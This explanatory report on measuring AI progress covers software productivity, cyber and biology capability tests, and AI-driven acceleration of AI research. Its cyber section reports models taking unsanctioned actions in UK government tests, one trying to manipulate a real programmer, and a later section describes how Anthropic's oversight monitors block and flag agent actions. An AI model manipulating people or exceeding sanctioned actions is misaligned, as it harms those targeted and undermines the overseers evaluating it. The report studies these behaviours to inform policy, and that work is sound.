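A large increase in coding speed can lead to a much smaller increase in releases, because people also have to decide what to build, review it, test it and get it approved. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, a 180% rise. The whole job then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of the original time, so the same team can make 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could make only 56% more.

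Demirer and colleagues describe the human steps as bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean extra AI was useless without extra human effort, and a high one would mean either could easily replace the other. At 0.25, extra AI alone helps, but not much. After release, users' limited time for new apps is another bottleneck.

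Quartz (2026) contrasts 741% more lines of code with 20% more releases. A vendor could quote the 741%, while a sceptic could use the same study to point out that app usage didn't rise at all. Releases and sales are more relevant than lines of code to the board of a company that sells software.

Measuring output by the human effort it replaces has a similar weakness. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce changes to OpenAI's Codex software. By these estimates, one contributor's changes would have taken the engineer more than 24 hours on a small but growing share of days. But nobody knows how much of that work the company would have paid an engineer to do.

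### Why national statistics lag

Even large gains in a few occupations make little difference to national output. If AI raises output by 30% in an industry that makes up 2% of the economy, total output rises by 0.6%, which statisticians could easily mistake for an ordinary good year. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue equals only about 0.2% of the American economy.

Delays make AI's effect on productivity harder to see. A firm has to buy AI, train its staff and redesign its work before it produces more, and its costs rise in the meantime. Statistical offices then need months to collect the data and often revise them for years.

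Some benefits of AI don't appear in economic statistics. Gross domestic product counts goods and services at market prices, so a patient who gets a useful explanation from a free chatbot adds nothing to it, and may reduce it by skipping a paid appointment. Improvements in quality are also hard to measure. If doctors used AI to write more accurate notes instead of seeing more patients, measured output might not change. AI can therefore bring real benefits while measured productivity stays flat, though flat productivity isn't evidence of those benefits.

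### Whether a lagging measure warns too late

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, separates the invention of new methods from their development into products and their spread through society. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and the effort to persuade law firms to adopt the tool. In this view, a minister who wants to know when AI will change legal work should pay more attention to adoption by law firms than to test scores.

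The weak link between coding and releases supports this argument. Anthropic's revenue is harder to reconcile with slow change, since it grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter. Customers can clearly start paying quickly, even if they take longer to reorganise their work.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens's reply to an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI may be very different from earlier technologies and that governments urgently need to prepare. Economic data are a poor guide for that preparation because they arrive late. If firms need a year to put a new ability to use, and time horizons grow tenfold a year, as METR estimates, then today's productivity figures reflect models with a tenth of the current horizon. A reader who looked only at Anthropic's slower revenue growth would have concluded that progress was slowing, although in the same filing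 the company warned that AI might "imminently" speed up its progress enough to meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration.

Some dangerous abilities may never show up in economic data, so governments can't rely on revenue to detect them. Few lawful customers would pay for help with a biological attack, and a developer that keeps a dangerous model off the market earns no sales revenue from it.

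Much of the disagreement about pace depends on how quickly firms can remove the human steps that slow AI down. The company that He and colleagues studied replaced part of its human review with AI. If other firms do the same, AI's effects could catch up with its abilities sooner than earlier technologies suggest, but with less human oversight. Removing human steps is easier in software, where automatic tests catch many mistakes, than in a hospital, where a doctor has to sign off.

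Despite this dispute, the two sides agree on several policies. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) calls for transparency from developers, independent audits and government capacity to track AI. Slow adoption may justify a cautious staffing plan, but it is no reason for a security ministry to wait for economic data before testing models for dangerous abilities.

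## Tests of dangerous ability in cyber attack and biology

A measure of AI progress tracks risk if it moves before or along with the ability to cause serious harm. Revenue may not do so. A measure that rises early enough can still be of little help if it goes up with almost every new model, because a minister can't tell which rise calls for action.

Governments and developers therefore also test for dangerous abilities directly. These tests need specialists, and some take months to build or run, so it is reasonable to ask whether a general index could replace them.

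### Whether a general index is enough

The argument for relying on an index such as the ECI has four premises:

1. Scores in different fields rise together.
2. Skill at cyber attack and dangerous biology rises with the rest.
3. It keeps step with the index, so the same index score always means about the same danger.
4. A model's scores reflect what a person could do with the model.

If all four were true, a ministry could pick a level on the index and prepare for the first model to reach it.

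Scores on existing benchmarks rise together, and cyber attack seems to fit the pattern. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks attack skills increasingly come from general improvements in autonomy and programming, without special training. Cyber and software abilities are also improving at similar speeds. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the doubling time of its cyber time horizon at 4.7 months, and calculates 4.2 months from METR's software results over much the same period.

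It is much less clear that dangerous abilities rise in step with the index. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity but only "High", one level lower, for biology and chemistry. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the model before its release, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes in biology and no step change, although models had become far better at cyber attack earlier in the year. A single index score can't show both the mixed results in biology and the large gains in cyber attack. OpenAI has its own version of the index, but its system card (the safety report that comes with a model) assesses the two areas separately, as outlined in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

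In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was about four months behind the frontier on the index. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested it directly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the latest frontier models, both at developing exploits and at attacking a simulated company network. The findings are compatible, since four months is a long time in this field, but a minister could not have learned from the index alone that the gap in cyber attack was large.

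Experiments are needed to show whether scores reflect what people can do with a model, and the largest one in biology found a wide gap between the two.

### Five kinds of direct evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Whether a model knows what experts know | Knowledge may not be enough to do the work |
| Simulated tasks | Whether a model can do a whole job by itself | The simulation may lack real obstacles |
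| Uplift studies | How much more people achieve with AI | The models may be out of date by publication |
| Demonstrated results | That a model has really done something | One success gives no success rate |
| Incidents | What happens when nobody planned it | Nobody knows how many went unnoticed |

Incidents can reveal things that testers weren't trying to measure. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 attempts to attack two simulated networks. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the attempts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5, without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real programmer. A table of success rates would have left out these actions, which depend on what a model chooses to do as well as what it can do.

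### Cyber attack

AISI's cyber time horizon comes from short, self-contained tasks. Its wording for one result is a good example for briefings to follow: with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, but three months later it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

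The suite then no longer had enough hard tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, even under a token limit that lowers measured time horizons. The model was clearly ahead of the trend, but AISI couldn't say by how much.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. AISI had tested an earlier version under the same name, so a briefing should give the test date as well as the model's name.

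AISI then spent five months building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It follows many good defensive practices, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

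| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". METR had tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and GPT-6 Astra was out by September. The top score on the general index rises by 14 points a year, or about 3.5 points in three months. Over roughly the same length of time, the success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% to 100%.

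As on tests of whole freelance projects, steady improvement can produce a jump like this when a job has many parts. If an attack has 32 steps and all must succeed, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing the attack from about 3% to 72%. This is only a rough picture, because real agents can retry a failed step, but it shows why a smooth index can give little warning of a sudden change in what attackers can do.

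Zero Energy is still an easier target than a well-run company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, which was right for measuring ability, but the public doesn't get that version. The number of runs is also small. A model with a true success rate of 78% would solve 12 out of 12 about one time in twenty.

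The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the range's design, responded without waiting for a test with active defenders. Constantin reports that its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

### The HAWK signature scheme

HAWK is an experimental digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message. An international team designed it to withstand future quantum computers (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review.

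In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 of model use. The researcher guiding the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

For the smallest key size, the expected number of operations needed to break HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic describes the general effect as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That is accurate because cryptographers count strength in powers of two, but a minister will think the change is far smaller than it is. But "67 million times easier" could cause needless alarm, because larger keys remain impractical to attack and nobody had put HAWK into use.

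With a demonstrated result like this, nobody has to argue that a test resembles reality, because the model did the actual work. However, the result doesn't give a success rate, because Anthropic published its strongest attacks and readers don't know how many other schemes the model tried and failed to weaken. Counting such results would also be a poor measure of progress. On the same day, Anthropic announced an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and an outside cryptographer's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) calls the two results "very different in quality".

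The HAWK case also shows that a formal measure can arrive late. Anthropic and academic partners released CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark for this kind of work, together with the attacks, so nobody could have used its trend line to predict them.

### Biology

In biology, models have done better than experts on question sets for some time. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical laboratory problems but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on it, outscoring 94% of expert virologists, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). On a similar test about human pathogens, 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, while human experts scored 31%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

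Each question in the pathogen test has several statements, and the model has to pick out exactly the right ones. On a question with only four statements, random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time, so 61% is a much better score than it would be in most exams. But the test doesn't show that models are twice as good as experts at handling pathogens, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the test involved no lab work.

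An uplift study can show whether a model's knowledge helps a beginner. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. The study had only 57 participants, who knew which group they were in, but the effect was large.

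The effect nearly disappeared in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models without safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for eight weeks, without a teacher or written protocol, on five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

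Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. AI seemed to help with one of the three, growing cells in culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

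Participants in this trial and in the study by Zhang and colleagues could use some of the same models, including o3. Although o3 could beat most virologists on a question set, beginners with access to it did about as badly in the laboratory as those without it. This is the strongest evidence against treating test scores as a direct measure of what people can do with a model.

Too few people succeeded in the trial to rule out that mid-2025 models helped. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The headline "AI gives no help with bioweapons" would therefore be wrong even about the models in the trial.

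The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the end, and the top score on the general index has risen 24 points since then. Some obstacles in the trial were the models' own mistakes, such as often suggesting the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and newer models may make fewer of these. Other obstacles may last longer. Beginners often couldn't recognise a bad answer, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

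The trial's result also can't be generalized to other users. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same model, while a novice outside the trial would face problems that the researchers removed, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. A ministry could use the result as a baseline for repeating the trial with current models, but not as an estimate of today's risk.

### When a 5% success rate is enough

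An agent that succeeds one time in twenty is of little use to a firm, but it may be enough for an attacker who can easily recognise a success and loses little from a failure. If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. For such an attacker, a horizon at 80% success greatly understates what a model can do.

A 5% success rate gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 tries only if the tries are independent. Suppose the model can always break into one network in 20 and never into the other 19. The average success rate is 5%, but someone who attacks one particular network 50 times has only a 5% chance of getting in. A criminal who attacks 50 different networks and is satisfied with breaking into any of them still has a 92% chance. The same test result can therefore mean that ordinary criminals pose a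 serious threat overall, even if the threat to any particular ministry is small.

Repeated tries also make an attacker more likely to be caught. If each try has a 2% chance of alerting somebody who can stop the attacker, the chance of an alert over 50 tries is about 64%. This is why it matters so much that Zero Energy has no defenders. Repeated tries are much harder in biology. Participants in the laboratory trial could try as often as they liked, but most ran out of time. Someone without a laboratory's measuring equipment also might not know whether an attempt had worked.

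Testers usually make too few attempts to detect low success rates. A model with a true success rate of 5% will fail ten runs in a row about 60% of the time, and testers will then report that it never succeeded. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, they would need 59 runs.

### Tests that understate ability

A test can make a model look less dangerous than it is by limiting its tokens or by counting refusals as failures. In one part of their study, Zhang and colleagues scored a model's refusal to answer as zero. That is reasonable for measuring what the public can get from a model, but a model that knows the answers and refuses to give them can then score as low as one that doesn't know them. A user who gets around the safeguards will still get those answers. SecureBio avoided this problem with GPT-6.2 Astra by also testing a version without safeguards.

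A test can also record a failure because the model gave up too soon. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve attacks on the weakened AES cipher, Claude replied that the task was impossible. A researcher told it that models tend not to try and need a lot of prompting, and later told it several times to look for hard, publishable findings. A few days later, Claude had the main idea for an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

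Tests with human users can also understate a model's ability. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices working with them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph for it to examine. Both studies therefore show what beginners got from the models in 2025. People with another year's experience of using AI, or with expert help, may get more.

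### From test results to thresholds

Developers turn this mixed evidence into a few levels. OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical level for each kind of danger, and the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists a separate set of biology tests for each level. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown weaknesses in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. AISI later said that its Zero Energy results supported the rating.

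Developers often have much less evidence in biology. Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protection, but Zhang and colleagues describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. A trial that small can hardly prove that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. The rating then depends largely on how much doubt the developer is willing to accept, so a briefing should state who made the judgment and whether anyone outside the company checked it.

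Threshold ratings can saturate, as benchmarks do. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated Critical for cybersecurity, although the newer model solved Zero Energy in about a third of the time and for 40% of the cost. A minister who follows only the ratings would miss this improvement.

A rating of ability also leaves out how well the safeguards work. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with one layer of protection switched off, rarely refused a set of dangerous requests, which SecureBio considers its most important finding about the model. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all the requests. The versions with full public safeguards had refused throughout, but the finding shows that a model's protection can weaken from one version to the next while its abilities hardly change.

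Safeguards on closed models matter less once people can download a model of similar ability and remove its safeguards. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber attack as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag also applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model able to solve Zero Energy would appear between about January and April 2027. Kimi K3's weak results suggest the wait could be longer, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps. Even so, unlike a rating of "Critical", a range of dates gives a ministry a deadline for improving its defences.

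## Measures of AI speeding up AI research

Tests of cyberattack and biology capabilities show what people outside a company could do with its models. Developers also track how well models can do AI research, an ability that matters first inside the company. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating this research produces, within months, progress that would take many years at the current rate.

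Faster AI research would steepen most of the other trends. If the top score on the general index rose by 28 points a year instead of 14, abilities that a ministry expected in two years would arrive in one. Public tests would show the change late, because a developer can use a new model for its own research before outsiders can test it. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says existing benchmarks are insufficient for tracking the automation of AI research. It adds that public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

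### Four measures that are easy to confuse

| Measure | Figure for Anthropic | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | over 80% (May 2026) | Whether the code was worth writing |
| Share of research that AI leads | 26% (August 2026) | How much time this saves |
| Speed-up of researchers | about 4 times (staff estimate, March 2026) | Whether a lack of compute holds them back |
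| Acceleration of capability | 1.9 times (October 2026) | Why progress sped up |

The shares can't go above 100%. The speed-up and the acceleration are multiples, so 1 means no change. Any of the four measures can rise without the others. For example, AI can write most of a company's code without making its researchers much faster, and faster researchers may still have to wait for the same scarce chips.

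### The arithmetic of partial automation

If AI writes 90% of a company's code, it is tempting to conclude that research goes ten times as fast, because people write only a tenth of the code. But, as with software releases, faster coding doesn't shorten the rest of the work, such as planning experiments and waiting for results. If coding takes 30% of researchers' time and AI makes it instant, the other 70% remains, so the work goes at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times, as fast. The general formula is:

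speed-up = 1 / (1 − coding's share of time + coding's share of time / speed-up of coding)

| Coding's share of the time | Coding ten times as fast | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

Research would go ten times as fast only if coding had taken 90% of the time and then became instant.

Checking AI-written code reduces the speedup. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time, AI writes 90% of the code, and checking that code takes a third as long as writing it would have. People then spend 3% of the original time on writing, 9% on checking and 70% on everything else, so the work goes only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

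The 90% may also include code that nobody would otherwise have written. If a researcher still writes 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 that nobody needs, AI has written 90% of the code with no gain in productivity. A post discussed on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar point and includes a guess that AI makes engineers less than twice as productive.

By the same formula, the later stages of automation can increase speed more than the early ones. In the 30% example, once coding is instant, removing half of the remaining work doubles the speed-up from 1.4 times to 2.9 times. Research can therefore accelerate more and more steeply even if the share of work that AI does rises steadily.

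Anthropic's data don't quite fit this simple picture. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding had taken 30% of the time and each project still needed the same amount of code, even instant coding would have raised all output, including code, only 1.4-fold. Engineers are therefore probably using much more code per project. Some of the extra code may replace other work, as when a quickly written tool saves an afternoon of reading, and some may be worth little.

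In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) assumes that each line of code is as good as before. Under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold figure would then imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is also doubtful, since Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

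### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

Estimates like these are weak evidence. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey used in the company's February risk report and found that it provided little information about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

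Even an exact measure of how fast researchers work would not give the pace of AI progress, because experiments also need compute. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, which Redwood interprets as a speed-up of about fortyfold. If each doubling of researchers' speed multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor, a fourfold speed-up would make progress 1.8 times as fast by Redwood's guess and 1.3 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate.

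Directly measuring how fast AI capabilities improve avoids this conversion but doesn't show what caused a change in pace. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024 coincided with the rise of reasoning models, so a new method can speed up progress without AI doing much of the research.

Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for "dramatic" acceleration, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises. First, capability must advance, or the company must expect it to, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI, and not just more compute or other inputs.

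### Anthropic's three measures

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures for three measures, along with its methods so that other developers could use them. This came a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

The measure of AI-led research uses a scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task. At level 4, AI does most of the task from a general instruction while people supervise, and at level 5 it works without human involvement. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, messages and other documents and sorted them into categories, with 378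 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it.

By these ratings, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. A minister who hears "AI leads 26% of the research" could easily think that AI does a quarter of it without people.

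Because Claude did the rating, the method is easy to repeat, but the result depends on where Claude draws the line between collaborating and leading. About two-thirds of the work was in the level just below that line. If a slightly more generous rater moved a fifth of this work up a level, the 26% would rise to about 39%. Anthropic could check for this by having people outside the company rate a sample of the same tasks.

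Anthropic reports how much its oversight monitors examine and stop. It analysed more than a billion decisions that agents made in August and found that a monitor that checks actions in advance had blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. The blocking rate can change because agents behave differently or because Anthropic adjusts the monitor, so anyone comparing two months in a briefing should say whether the monitor stayed the same.

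The remaining measure is how compute is divided between AI development and safety research. Anthropic calculated it for one week, 13 to 20 July, which may not be typical if a large training run started or ended around then. The company calls compute one of the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research. It cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute doesn't show how much effort goes into safety.

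### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a more independent estimate on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

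METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

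Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also reports that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Based on the public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

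METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause.

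Press coverage omitted some of these qualifications. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and its baseline is a 19-month period. The restriction to such tasks matters because Claude was still much weaker at choosing research goals, as Anthropic acknowledged in June.

An estimate of 1.9 with a range that extends above 2 can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the twofold threshold it warned investors about. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

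When an estimate is close to a threshold, its wording can affect what readers conclude. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

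Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the November assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations.

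### TasteVal

Researchers can test some of this ability without access to a company's internal data. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, which is part of what researchers call "research taste". It has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested describes each experiment, and a separate coding agent carries it out. The coding agent is the same in every run, which limits how much programming skill affects the result.

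Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two per task. They used the experts' best attempt on each task as the baseline. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much chip time the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2.

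Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Including chip time and pay, each attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the models' final results, measured against the expert's result, showed no such acceleration and doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends come from the same runs, but they can differ because progress on a hard problem often slows down. A model that finishes only slightly ahead of an expert may therefore have passed the expert's final score in half the time. A speaker could use TasteVal to claim that AI's research ability doubles either every 3 months or every 14.6 months. The compute multiplier is more relevant if a developer mainly wants to reach known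 goals with fewer chip hours, and the final score is more relevant if the developer mainly wants better results than it can get now.

The tasks also leave out some of the hardest parts of research, such as choosing a problem worth solving and working without quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. An AI rater checked 540 of the models' submissions and found none that introduced a component absent from the existing literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this doesn't show that people were more inventive on these tasks.

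Even so, a small benchmark can have a large effect on forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into a published forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes progress on eight single-chip tasks carries over to research on huge clusters.

### Company interests and outside access

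In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that METR's assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may pay more for a company whose research seems to be speeding itself up. Salvaggio calls the assessment "commissioned" and notes METR's close ties to the industry. METR took no payment, but it depended on Anthropic for access, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish.

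The company sometimes benefits from a low number. In August, a figure below 2 kept Anthropic under its own threshold, and the public version of its report was worded with more certainty about that than the private one. Readers therefore can't correct for bias just by lowering every figure a developer publishes.

Salvaggio's stronger objection is that gains on tests a computer can grade may not extend to research judgment. Salvaggio cites a study in which agents tackled the questions behind unpublished papers by human researchers, who then graded the results. The agents could do the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again. The objection is a good reason to keep the words "on well-specified tasks" in any summary of METR's finding, but it doesn't refute the finding.

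Developers also choose which measures to publish. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview picked a better next step than a human researcher in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for its best model in November 2025. But, as Tom's Hardware notes, Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments when the human's choice could have been better. The 64% therefore doesn't show that the model has better judgment than researchers in general, though the rise from 51% is informative because the models faced the same kind of test. Tom's Hardware also criticises Anthropic for not separating the gains due to AI research from those due to more compute, more data and human work. OpenAI likewise chose which measures to report in its internal study.

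Outside reviewers can correct some of these problems if they have enough access. METR found the miscounted survey answer in the February report and the less certain estimate behind the August report. That estimate was visible only in the private version. Anthropic now plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. They would monitor measures like the three Anthropic published in September, verify safety practices and report incidents.

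Such access is more useful if reviewers can see the same data from every major developer and follow the same measures over time. Otherwise, a company that reports openly may look more dangerous than one that reports nothing. Governments could also ask for evidence that companies don't want to publish. Mowshowitz urges the US Congress to subpoena METR's full report. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was to avoid helping other developers, which is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from officials who would read it in confidence.

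## How non-experts read growth and uncertainty

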